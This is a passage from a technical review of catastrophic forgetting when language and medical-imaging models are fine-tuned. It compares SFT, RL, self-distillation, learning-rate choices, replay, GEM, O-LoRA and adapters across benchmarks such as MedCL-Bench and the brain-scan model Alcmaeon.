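Chen and colleagues also question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their runs, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. Their KL values were more than ten times larger on some tasks than on others, and pooling them may have weakened the correlation. But the prediction also failed within a single task. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on general knowledge, imitating a larger model produced a larger KL divergence than imitating its own earlier answers (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting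 (a loss of 28.9 points against 34.6).

On-policy training normally needs a grader. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to do it with example answers alone. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses two copies of the same model. The "student" receives only the question, and the "teacher" also receives an expert's answer to it. Each training step goes as follows:

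1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. At each word of that answer, the teacher computes how likely every possible next word should be, given the expert's answer in its prompt.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-word probabilities closer to the teacher's, which reduces the KL divergence between them.
4. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves without changing abruptly.

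The method works only if the teacher is better than the student and still close to the original model. On tool use, the original model solved 42% of the examples by itself and all of them when its prompt included the expert's answer. The teacher's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on six benchmarks of its earlier abilities.

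| New task | Score before | After SFT | After SDFT | Earlier abilities after SFT | Earlier abilities after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SFT can even damage performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical examples that did not include the reasoning. SFT shortened its responses and lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%.

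SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. It did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion parameters, which learned too poorly from an example in its prompt to serve as a teacher. *iSDFT* (2026), a follow-up paper, notes that SDFT treats the teacher's prediction as the complete target, which favours learning over stability.

Shenfeld and colleagues weakened their comparison by choosing, for each method, the settings that scored best on the new task, regardless of how much the model forgot.

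### The case for a lower learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued that this way of choosing settings explains much of the forgetting that researchers had blamed on SFT. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Batch size, the number of examples in each step, also matters because smaller batches mean more steps per pass through the data.

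The learning rate would not affect where training on B ends in the two-weight model, but in a large network it can affect which of many possible solutions training reaches.

Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
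| SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

With the lower learning rate and batch size, SFT scored 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities but 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. A developer who chose settings by the tool-use score alone would have picked the ones that caused more forgetting.

They also reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change in other abilities, in percentage points.

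| New task and model size | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and batch size | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, 8 billion | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Instruction following, 8 billion | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| General knowledge, 1 billion | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Instruction following, 1 billion | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

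The new settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. With them, SFT retained about as much as RL on the larger model but still retained less on the smaller one. The "original settings" may not be the ones that produced the published results. Joshi and colleagues took the learning rates from the released training script, and for the larger model the script's rate is ten times the one Chen and colleagues give in their paper. Training at the script's rate did, however, reproduce severe forgetting.

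Chen and colleagues had anticipated the argument. They found that a low learning rate reduced forgetting but fell short on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. However, they compared only two rates, a factor of ten apart. For the small model, Joshi and colleagues used a rate between those two and cut the batch size from 128 to 16, which gives eight times as many steps per pass.

The reply does not refute *RL's Razor*, which tried many settings for each method and still found SFT worse. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun that comparison, which used a model with 3 billion weights. Their own results at 1 billion also favour RL, so RL's advantage may be larger in small models. The two papers may also be compatible. If a low learning rate keeps the model's outputs close to the original, the low KL divergence would predict that SFT forgets little, but nobody in this exchange has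 reported measuring that divergence.

A low learning rate makes training slower. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that halving an already low rate in very small models doubled the number of steps needed without further reducing forgetting. It also found that better settings could not prevent some forgetting in small models trained on a huge amount of text. These models have little spare capacity, so they must lose something old to learn something new.

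Replay reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did, and it allowed fast training at a high learning rate. It also required no stored data, because the model generated the text itself. Marek and colleagues gave a Llama model with 1 billion weights only the marker that opens a document, then penalised changes in its predictions on the text it produced while it learned to write hardware code. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The method would suit a hospital that cannot obtain the pretraining data, but freely generated text probably contains few rare cases, so the hospital would still have to test the model on those separately.

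### Choosing a version by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing among versions trained with different settings. Let $\Delta_L$ be the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ the change in the average score on earlier abilities, which is negative if the model forgets. The first rule picks the version with the highest joint score,

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R .$$

The second sets a forgetting budget $\epsilon$ and picks the version with the largest gain that stays within it:

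$$\text{maximise } \Delta_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_R \le \epsilon .$$

On chemistry, the SFT version with the best new-task score gained 36.8 points and lost 8.5, for a joint score of 28.3. The version with the best joint score, 33.2, gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Choosing the SDFT version by joint score instead of chemistry score alone also reduced its loss, from 6.4 points to 3.2.

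This table shows the gains under two forgetting budgets. The bar exam is the multiple-choice part of the licensing test for US lawyers.

| New task | Method | Gain with a 2-point budget | Gain with a 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 7.3 | 7.3 |
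| Bar exam | SDFT | 8.6 | 18.5 |

The methods are close on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam once the budget reaches 3 points. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe, which helps a developer who can do only a few training runs.

The results were similar for a model with 14 billion weights. Under the joint score, SFT gained 26.5 points on chemistry and lost 1.3, while SDFT gained 29.8 and lost 3.1. On the bar exam, SDFT again gained more (24.6 points against 19.9) and lost less (3.0 against 5.3). High learning rates still caused catastrophic forgetting in this model.

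Like any average, both rules can hide a large loss in one ability, which matters for safety decisions. With nine groups of earlier abilities, a 2-point budget permits an 18-point loss in one group if the other eight stay the same. The chemistry version lost 1.4 points on average, but it lost 9.0 points in instruction following, which a 5.8-point gain in coding partly offset. The joint score is even worse because a large enough gain on the new task can make up for any loss. A hospital or car maker would need a separate limit for each critical ability.

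The same caution applies to a shortcut that Joshi and colleagues tested. Measuring only three of the nine groups (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led them to the same settings as measuring all nine. This reduces the testing needed during the search, but the developer still has to run the other tests on the chosen version.

They also looked for a warning sign that would not require testing on old tasks. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the error on the new task distinguished runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. They do not list KL divergence among the signals they tried, although *RL's Razor* had proposed it for this purpose.

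They do not explain why the learning rate has this effect, and they trained all the weights, so the results may not carry over to adapters. They also had difficulty reproducing the full extent of the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for SFT. They could not rerun the medical experiment because its data was unavailable, so nobody has shown that a lower learning rate would have closed the gap in that experiment. As with EWC, a developer's statement that it used RL, SDFT or a low learning rate is little assurance by itself.

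### Whether the knowledge is erased or out of reach

Most of the losses Joshi and colleagues measured were on tests where the model had to write out an answer. At the highest learning rate, those scores fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. Some of the knowledge may therefore have survived in a form the model no longer used when writing.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had proposed an explanation of this kind, called implicit inference, in 2024. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a language model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and forgetting happens when it infers the wrong one. A carefully chosen prompt can then restore the old ability.

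Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea with invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

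Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the first group and tested them on the other half. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from what the model had stored earlier. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken after the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96% in those taken at the end. They call this kind of recoverable loss "spurious forgetting", and they found that refusals of harmful requests can return in the same way.

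Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. Accuracy on the old questions was 11% after ordinary training and at best 13% with elastic weight consolidation. Freezing the network's lower layers raised accuracy to 44% without any old data, and replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

The same training run can both hide and erase knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also used invented biographies, and arranged the data so that the new facts shared no answers with one group of old facts. Recall of that group collapsed early in training. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the old ones never reappeared in the data, and then slowly declined.

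The collapse happened because the network's internal representations of all these old facts shifted in the same direction, towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute the decline to changes specific to each fact, and consider only that part of the forgetting catastrophic.

In OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, recall of old facts recovered on its own when the new facts were about invented people, but kept falling when they were about real products. Removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts in both cases. In the biography experiments, recall fell further at higher learning rates, so some of the forgetting that a low learning rate prevents may be a loss of access to facts the model still stores.

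Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, located much of the forgetting in the network's output layer. Before choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, using a separate row of output weights for each. If a token never appears in the new data, every training step lowers its score. The change is tiny because the model already gives the token a low probability. But Adam, the usual method for turning errors into weight changes, divides each change by its typical size, so a tiny change that always goes in the same direction becomes almost a full step.

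Adam also has a small constant, $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the forgetting budget), that shrinks updates to weights with very small gradients. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and has typical size $s$, the weight moves by a fraction $s/(s+\epsilon)$ of a full step. With $s = 10^{-7}$ and the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the weight moves 91% of a full step. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts this to 0.1%, while a weight with $s = 10^{-3}$ still moves 91% of a full step.

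In five experiments with Korean text, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting, measured as the rise in prediction error on older kinds of text. It did not reduce learning. Raising $\epsilon$ for the output weights alone prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven experiments, on models with up to 12 billion weights, but an eighth experiment was unstable. Editing the affected weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

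The effect of freezing the output weights depends on the new data. It was much smaller when Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models had already seen often. A developer can estimate the risk of forgetting before fine-tuning by counting how many words in the older text are rare in the new data. A model fine-tuned on a hospital's new reports could forget the name of a rare disease that never appears in them, although Han and colleagues did not test medical text.

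A missed diagnosis fails the patient whether the deployed model's knowledge is erased or hidden, but the repair differs. A new prompt or brief retraining on old examples may be enough to recover hidden knowledge. If the knowledge is erased, the developer needs the old data or has to return to the previous version of the model. Damage to the output weights also requires returning to the previous version, because the known remedy works only during training.

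The old tests need to be rerun on a repaired model, using the prompt that the clinic or the car will use. Their timing also matters. In the biography experiments, recall collapsed, recovered and then declined within one training run, so a test at one point was a poor guide to the model's recall later in the run.

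## A biomedical language model trained on ten tasks in turn

Most of the experiments on training methods and learning rates updated a model once. A hospital's language model may need several updates a year, and each can damage what the model learned from earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues built the benchmark MedCL-Bench (March 2026) to measure how that damage builds up. They trained a model on ten biomedical text datasets in turn, retesting it after each one on all the datasets used so far.

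The datasets cover five kinds of task: answering questions, checking scientific and health claims, finding relations between things such as genes and diseases, classifying passages, and labelling articles by topic. In DDI, one of the relation datasets, the model reads a sentence that names two drugs and picks the kind of interaction it describes. In LitCovid, the model lists all the topics that apply to an article on COVID-19, such as treatment or prevention. Zeng and colleagues used at most 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples from each dataset.

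They compared eleven strategies, including plain sequential training and, as a reference, training on all ten datasets at once. They tested every strategy on the same eight task orders. The main experiments used T5-base, an older Google text model with 222 million weights.

### Ten rounds of training

Joint training reached an average accuracy of about 76%. Plain sequential training ended between 19% and 36%, with backward transfer (BWT) as low as −57.69 points.

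The model learned the tasks before forgetting them. With ten tasks, the average accuracy just after learning each one equals the final average minus 0.9 times BWT. If the lowest final average and the lowest BWT came from the same run, this accuracy was 19 + 0.9 × 57.69, or about 71%, not far below that of joint training.

A final average of 19% is about as low as guessing would give, or lower. Two of the datasets have two possible answers, one has three and another has four. Guessing at random on those four and getting every answer wrong on the other six would give an average of about 16% across all ten. The model may therefore have been answering old questions in the manner of its newest task, and some of the loss may be recoverable, like the "spurious forgetting" in the experiments with invented biographies. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell, but the retraining test from those experiments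 could help.

The training settings may also have made plain training perform worse than it could. Zeng and colleagues used the same learning rate for every strategy on a given model, but Joshi and colleagues found that a lower rate can prevent much of the forgetting.

A separate adapter for each task gave the best retention for the computing time. Replay also protected the earlier tasks well, but took roughly four to nine times as much computing as plain training. EWC and a simpler penalty on all weight changes helped only a little on T5-base. Joint training took about twice as much computing as plain training on T5-base, so a developer who still has all the old data may need less computing to retrain on everything than to use replay.

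The replay memory held only five examples per task. By the tenth task that is 45 old examples beside up to 1,000 new ones, so replay probably needs so much computation because of how often the software reuses the old examples. Five examples per task is also very few, so MedCL-Bench probably understates what replay can do. In *Continual Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Madotto, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on 37 kinds of assistant dialogue, such as booking flights or hotels. When the model only had to recognise what the user wanted, increasing the memory from 10 to 500 examples per task raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 85.9%, close to the 87.5% of joint training.

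The next table shows those dialogue results alongside an experiment on 15 text classification tasks from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The dialogue figures in the table come from a harder version in which the same model also wrote the replies, with 50 stored examples per task for replay. A-GEM is a variant of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's GEM that needs less computation, and O-LoRA is Wang and colleagues' own method. All figures are percentages of correct answers after the last task.

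| Strategy | 15 text tasks | 37 kinds of dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| EWC | 45.1 | 4.0 |
| Replay | 54.2 | 81.1 |
| A-GEM | – | 34.0 |
| O-LoRA | 69.6 | – |
| Separate adapters | – | 90.5 |
| Separate full models | 78.1 | – |
| Joint training | 76.5 | 95.5 |

EWC helped in only one of the two experiments. Keeping separate weights for each task worked nearly as well as joint training or better in both.

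### How GEM corrects a training step

GEM stands for gradient episodic memory. Like replay, it stores some examples from each earlier task, but it uses them to check each training step instead of training on them directly. A gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the error fastest, and ordinary training moves them the opposite way. At each step, GEM computes the gradient $g$ on the new data and a gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of each earlier task $k$. If

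$$g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for every earlier task } k,$$

a small step on the new data should not raise the error on the stored examples, and training goes ahead. If the product is negative for some task, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest direction that satisfies all the conditions. With a single earlier task, that direction is

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_k}{g_k\cdot g_k}\,g_k .$$

In the two-weight model, training on B starts at (1, 1), where the error and gradient on A are both zero, so GEM leaves the first step unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, this step moves the weights to (1.2, 1) and raises the output on A from 2 to 2.2. The gradient on B is now (−1.8, 0) and the gradient on A is (0.2, 0.2). Their dot product is negative (−0.36), so GEM changes the gradient on B to (−0.9, 0.9). Each later step then raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount, which keeps the output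 on A at 2.2. Training ends at (3, −0.8), close to the joint solution of (3, −1), whereas plain training ended with an output of 4 on A.

GEM protects only what its stored examples represent. On a 20-task image benchmark, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato raised its final accuracy from 48.7% to 65.4% by enlarging the total memory from 200 to 5,120 examples. GEM is also slow, because training on the tenth task requires nine extra gradients at every step. In MedCL-Bench's tests on T5-base, it was among the strongest methods but took more than six times as much computing as plain training. Madotto and colleagues found GEM impractical for large language models and used A-GEM instead.

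### Why O-LoRA still forgets

O-LoRA, short for orthogonal low-rank adaptation, trains a new LoRA adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. It needs no stored data. Wang and colleagues write the weight change for task $i$ as $\Delta W_i = A_iB_i$, the reverse of the order in the original LoRA formula, and add a penalty while training on task $t$:

$$\lambda\sum_{i<t}\lVert A_i^{\top}A_t\rVert^2 .$$

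The penalty is zero when the new adapter's directions are at right angles to those of all the earlier adapters. After training, the model adds up all the changes, so an input $x$ produces

$$h = W_0x + \Delta W_1x + \dots + \Delta W_tx .$$

Forgetting remains possible because the changes for all tasks are added together. An input from task 1 also passes through the changes for every later task, and the penalty does not require those changes to have no effect on it. In *Learning Attentional Mixture of LoRAs for Language Model Continual Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute much of O-LoRA's forgetting to this indiscriminate adding.

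The two-weight model shows when the idea works. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0). Learning A changes them by (1, 1), so the change for B must be at right angles to (1, 1). The only such change that solves B is (2, −2), giving (3, −1), which solves both tasks. But suppose the pretrained model can already do A, with weights (1, 1). Then A's adapter stays at zero and doesn't constrain B's, so training ends at (3, 1), as it does with plain LoRA. The adapters contain little information about abilities that came from pretraining, so O-LoRA can do little to protect them.

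Wang and colleagues' own results fit this. They first trained LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, and it then scored 37.5% on a four-option general-knowledge test. After training on four classification tasks, it scored 23.3% with one ordinary LoRA adapter and 33.6% with O-LoRA. Since guessing scores 25%, the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance even with O-LoRA.

Yang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?*, give two other reasons: the penalty never reaches zero in practice, and adapters for different tasks still change many of the same individual weights. They added a second penalty that pushes most entries of each adapter towards zero, which raised accuracy on the 15 text tasks from 69.6% to 72.4%. Liu and colleagues reached 72.6% by learning how much weight to give each adapter. Each remedy closes about a third of the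 gap to separate full models. Yang and colleagues' penalty also made the changes to the model's weights much smaller overall, so its success does not prove that shared weights were the cause.

In MedCL-Bench, O-LoRA performed much worse than replay or separate adapters on the larger models. Zeng and colleagues suspect that O-LoRA compresses each task into too few weights. Training few weights does not in itself protect against forgetting. According to *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), an adapter's size affects forgetting only when the tasks' updates point in similar directions.

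### Choosing between separate adapters

Separate adapters give each task its own small set of weights. An input passes through only the frozen original model and one adapter, so training on task 10 cannot change how the model handles task 1, provided the system still picks adapter 1 for task 1 inputs.

Somebody or something therefore has to know which task each input belongs to. Madotto and colleagues let the model work it out. They run the input through every adapter in turn and compute its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

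$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The adapter with the lowest perplexity handles the input. This picked the right one 94% to 98% of the time, but 37 adapters mean 37 passes for every input.

Choosing the wrong adapter can look just like forgetting. Suppose the right adapter answers 90% of an old task's questions correctly and a wrong one answers none. Accuracy on that task is 90% when there is only one adapter, but falls to 85.5% when there are ten and the system chooses correctly 95% of the time, even though the old task's weights have not changed. Each new adapter gives the system another way to choose wrongly, so a developer has to retest the choice on old inputs at each release.

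Choosing an adapter is easiest when the tasks look different, as they do in MedCL-Bench, where one dataset has placeholders such as "@GENE" in its sentences and others begin with a question. Reports from two hospitals may look almost the same and still need different adapters. In that case, the software can often select the adapter by which hospital sent the report, or by other available information, instead of relying on the text.

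*Latent-LoRA* (2026) estimates how likely an input is to belong to each task and blends the stored adapters accordingly. In four comparisons, its forgetting ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 points, compared with 3.41 to 17.23 points for O-LoRA.

Isolating tasks also has a drawback, because one task can't benefit from another. In Madotto and colleagues' dialogues, the model with separate adapters left 31.8% of the required details out of its replies, compared with 17.7% for the model with replay.

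### Task order, scoring and model size

Task order greatly affected the results of several strategies in MedCL-Bench, including some with good averages. Results varied least for separate adapters and TCL, both of which train a small set of weights for each task. O-LoRA's accuracy on the 15 text tasks ranged from 64.8% to 72.3% across just three orders.

Similarity between tasks partly explains this. In experiments from *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a later task caused more forgetting when it was less similar to the earlier one, and placing two similar tasks close together reduced forgetting. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) shows, in a simplified model, that the effect of similarity depends on whether two tasks are adjacent or far apart in the sequence.

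A hospital cannot use this to arrange its updates, because it doesn't control when new drugs and diseases appear. It needs a method that works even when the tasks come in a bad order, and MedCL-Bench covers only eight of the 3,628,800 possible orders. Published results can also be optimistic. Wang and colleagues used different penalty strengths for different tasks and orders, from 0.02 to 5, which a developer who doesn't know the next task cannot do.

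Forgetting also differed between task families. The model forgot most on LitCovid, the only multi-label dataset, and least on tasks with a short fixed list of answers. Some of this difference comes from the scoring. Zeng and colleagues count a LitCovid answer as correct only if the whole set of topics is right. If there were seven possible topics and the model judged each one independently with 95% accuracy, it would get the whole set right 70% of the time. At 85% accuracy per topic, it would do so only 32% of the time, so a 10-point loss per topic becomes a 38-point loss in the score. On a yes-or-no dataset, guessing keeps the score near 50% however much the model forgets. A missing topic can still matter in practice, for instance if someone searching for articles on treatment never sees the one they need.

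Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, and found that larger models did not always do better. Some strategies did worse on the smaller Qwen model than on T5-base. The larger Qwen model forgot much less under many strategies, especially replay and regularisation. Separate adapters also did better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, but they did not regain the lead they had on T5-base. GEM ended at 38.22% on the smaller Qwen model and 55.60% on the larger, below both replay and regularisation.

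The reason is unclear because T5 and Qwen differ in design and pretraining as well as size, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain GEM's collapse. They also trained the Qwen models in only one task order and with fewer passes through the data, and a different order might have changed the ranking. A method's success on one model is therefore probably weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

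### What the benchmark can tell a hospital

Most of the ten tasks concern published research, such as deciding whether a sentence reports a link between a gene and a disease, and none is a diagnosis. A model could do well on all of them without being able to interpret a patient's notes. The largest model has 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. The tests use at most 500 examples per dataset, so they contain too few rare cases to show whether the model has forgotten them.

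Training on ten different tasks in a row, each with its own set of answers, is also harsher than most product updates, which usually extend a task the model already performs. Even a broad update sometimes does little damage. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers put clinical language models through further pretraining and then merged the weights of different versions. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model matched or exceeded the original's average on German tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Averages can hide losses on individual tests, but none of these results resembles a fall from 76% to 19%.

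The percentages in MedCL-Bench therefore do not predict how a hospital's next release will perform. The benchmark is more useful earlier, when a developer is choosing an update method. It takes little compute to run on small models, and if a method makes a model forget most of its earlier tasks there, the developer should have a good explanation before anyone uses the method on patients' records.

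The test procedure is also worth repeating with the tasks a developer's product already performs and the updates the developer expects, in place of the ten datasets. The developer would train the production model on these in several orders and test every task after every update to see which update caused a loss. The results from the worst order matter more than the average across orders. If the product uses separate adapters, the test inputs should not include task labels unless the hospital's software will supply them in use.

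## Medical imaging models extended to new scans, hospitals and diseases

MedCL-Bench tests whether a model can still interpret sentences about medicine. Imaging models are closer to diagnosis, and a hospital may want to update one whenever it buys a new scanner or starts looking for another disease. In 2026, four research groups trained imaging models on a series of datasets and measured what the models forgot. The largest experiment used Alcmaeon, a brain-scan model described in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026).

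### A brain-scan model extended four times

Alcmaeon learned from about 425,000 three-dimensional MRI scans and maps computed from such scans, with no diagnoses attached. Its task was to compress each scan into a compact code and then rebuild the scan from the code. Training began with UK Biobank, a large research collection of mostly healthy adults. Mamalakis and colleagues then trained the model on four more groups of scans, in this order:

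1. healthy older people
2. people with neurodegenerative diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's
3. people in studies of brain development and psychiatric conditions
4. adults with brain tumours

They put tumours last because tumours distort the anatomy, which makes that step the hardest test of retention.

Mamalakis and colleagues compared plain sequential training, EWC and their own method, Graph-Blueprint Pruning (GBP). GBP divides the network into modules and scores each one by multiplying the module's outputs by the gradient of the error with respect to those outputs. The score is high when a small proportional change in the outputs would change the error a lot. GBP then permanently freezes the highest-scoring modules, so later training can change only the rest. Despite its name, it removes nothing from the network. By the end of the tumour stage, it had frozen 63 of the 149 modules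 in the part that compresses and rebuilds scans. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that a longer sequence of updates may leave too few modules free to learn.

Their main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}} ,$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the rebuilt scan and the original. A fall of 10 dB means ten times the error. Forgetting here is the drop from a model's best score on an earlier group to its final score, averaged over the earlier groups. Mamalakis and colleagues ran the experiment both with and without the empty background around the brain.

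| Training method | Forgetting, no background | Final average, no background | Forgetting, with background | Final average, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 5.93 | 14.83 | 4.83 | 25.12 |
| EWC | 10.20 | 10.75 | 3.22 | 25.92 |
| GBP | 0.03 | 21.20 | 2.04 | 23.92 |

Without the background, plain training multiplied the error on earlier groups by about four, EWC multiplied it by about ten, and GBP barely changed it. Including the background raised every score, because background is easy to rebuild, and it also changed the ranking. EWC's penalty became so restrictive that training on the tumour scans left the model unchanged. GBP still forgot the least, but it had also learned the least and ended with the lowest average.

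These results come from the smallest of four versions, which has about 33 million weights. Mamalakis and colleagues report that GBP also beat EWC at other sizes. But their detailed scores for a version with 580 million weights measure how well it learned each new group, not how much it forgot, so they cannot show whether a larger brain model forgets less. On tumour scans, that version reached 12.0 dB after plain training and 21.3 dB with GBP, almost the same as the smallest version's scores. The EWC scores for the two sizes match to two decimal places on all four groups, which is probably a copying error.

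### Whether the brain model lost anything a doctor would miss

The plain-trained model also did badly on the tumour scans it had just learned from, scoring 12.0 dB. A model trained only on tumour scans scored just 12.9 dB. In most forgetting experiments, the model does well on the new task and worse on the old ones, so something else may have gone wrong here.

A second measure, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local patterns in two images and largely ignores differences in overall brightness. By this measure, plain training caused no forgetting. When the network took two images at a time, GBP did worst, losing 0.092 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training had rewarded SSIM, so the rebuilt scans could drift in brightness without penalty, and PSNR would count that drift as error. If this happened, simple rescaling might recover part of the lost PSNR.

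Mamalakis and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal features were still useful for diagnosis by training small classifiers on them to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Accuracy was 74.3% with GBP and 72.4% with both plain training and EWC, a difference within the spread of the results. EWC's features supported this diagnosis about as well as GBP's, although EWC had been far worse at rebuilding scans. GBP and EWC also tied at ranking 1,551 glioma patients by risk of death. GBP clearly led only in predicting survival after tumour surgery, with an accuracy of 75.2% against 59.4% for plain training and 43.9% for EWC, but that test had just 49 patients.

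These comparisons are between training methods, not between the model before and after an update. They also used newly trained classifiers. A hospital's existing classifier, trained on features from the old version of the model, could fail on the new version even if a new classifier would work. The hospital would have to test the whole diagnostic system, including its existing classifier.

### Which layers can change

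Freezing part of a network helps only if the rest can learn the new task without disturbing the old one. This is impossible in the two-weight model, because freezing $w_1$ prevents the model from learning B, and freezing $w_2$ still lets $w_1$ move from 1 to 3, which causes the same forgetting as before.

Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, tested which layers of a larger network are safe to train. Their model segments scans, which means it outlines organs and diseased tissue. Its encoder shrinks the image in steps to a small central layer, the bottleneck, and its decoder enlarges the result in steps to produce the outline. The model first learned to outline the uterine wall, the uterine cavity, fibroids and cysts from 214 MRI scans. It then learned to outline endometrial tumours from 108 combined PET/CT scans.

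The score is the Dice coefficient. If $P$ is the area the model marks and $T$ is the correct area,

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P\cap T|}{|P|+|T|} ,$$

which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. A model trained only on the MRI task averaged about 0.65. Each row of the table adds the next encoder and decoder layers outwards from the bottleneck.

| Layers trained on the tumour task | Weights trained | Dice lost on the MRI task | Dice on the tumour task |
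|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 5.5 million | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| One pair added | 19.8 million | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Two pairs added | 33.9 million | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Three pairs added | 42.5 million | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Whole network | 44.4 million | 0.64 | 0.87 |

Only the deepest layers could change without much harm, but training them alone produced poor tumour outlines. Training three or more pairs destroyed nearly all of the MRI skill. The average change per weight was similar in every row, so it was a poor predictor of the loss. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the outer encoder layers process the image first, and all later layers depend on their output.

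Saqib and colleagues then gave each layer its own learning rate, with lower rates where the gradients were large relative to the weights. With two pairs added, this cut the average loss over three runs from 0.36 to 0.05, while the tumour score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Using a quarter of the usual learning rate for every layer also reduced the loss, from 0.27 to 0.10 in a single run, without lowering the tumour score, which is consistent with what Joshi and colleagues found in language models. But when the whole network was trainable, separate learning rates made no difference and the loss stayed at 0.64.

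Which layers are safe to train also depends on the new task. When the second dataset was MRI scans of endometriosis, training the bottleneck and two pairs lowered the score on the first dataset by 0.64 instead of 0.27. Saqib and colleagues treat this experiment as exploratory because they had looked at the test results when choosing the type of MRI. The result is still a good reason not to reuse a list of "safe" layers from one update to the next.

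### Separate adapters for different images

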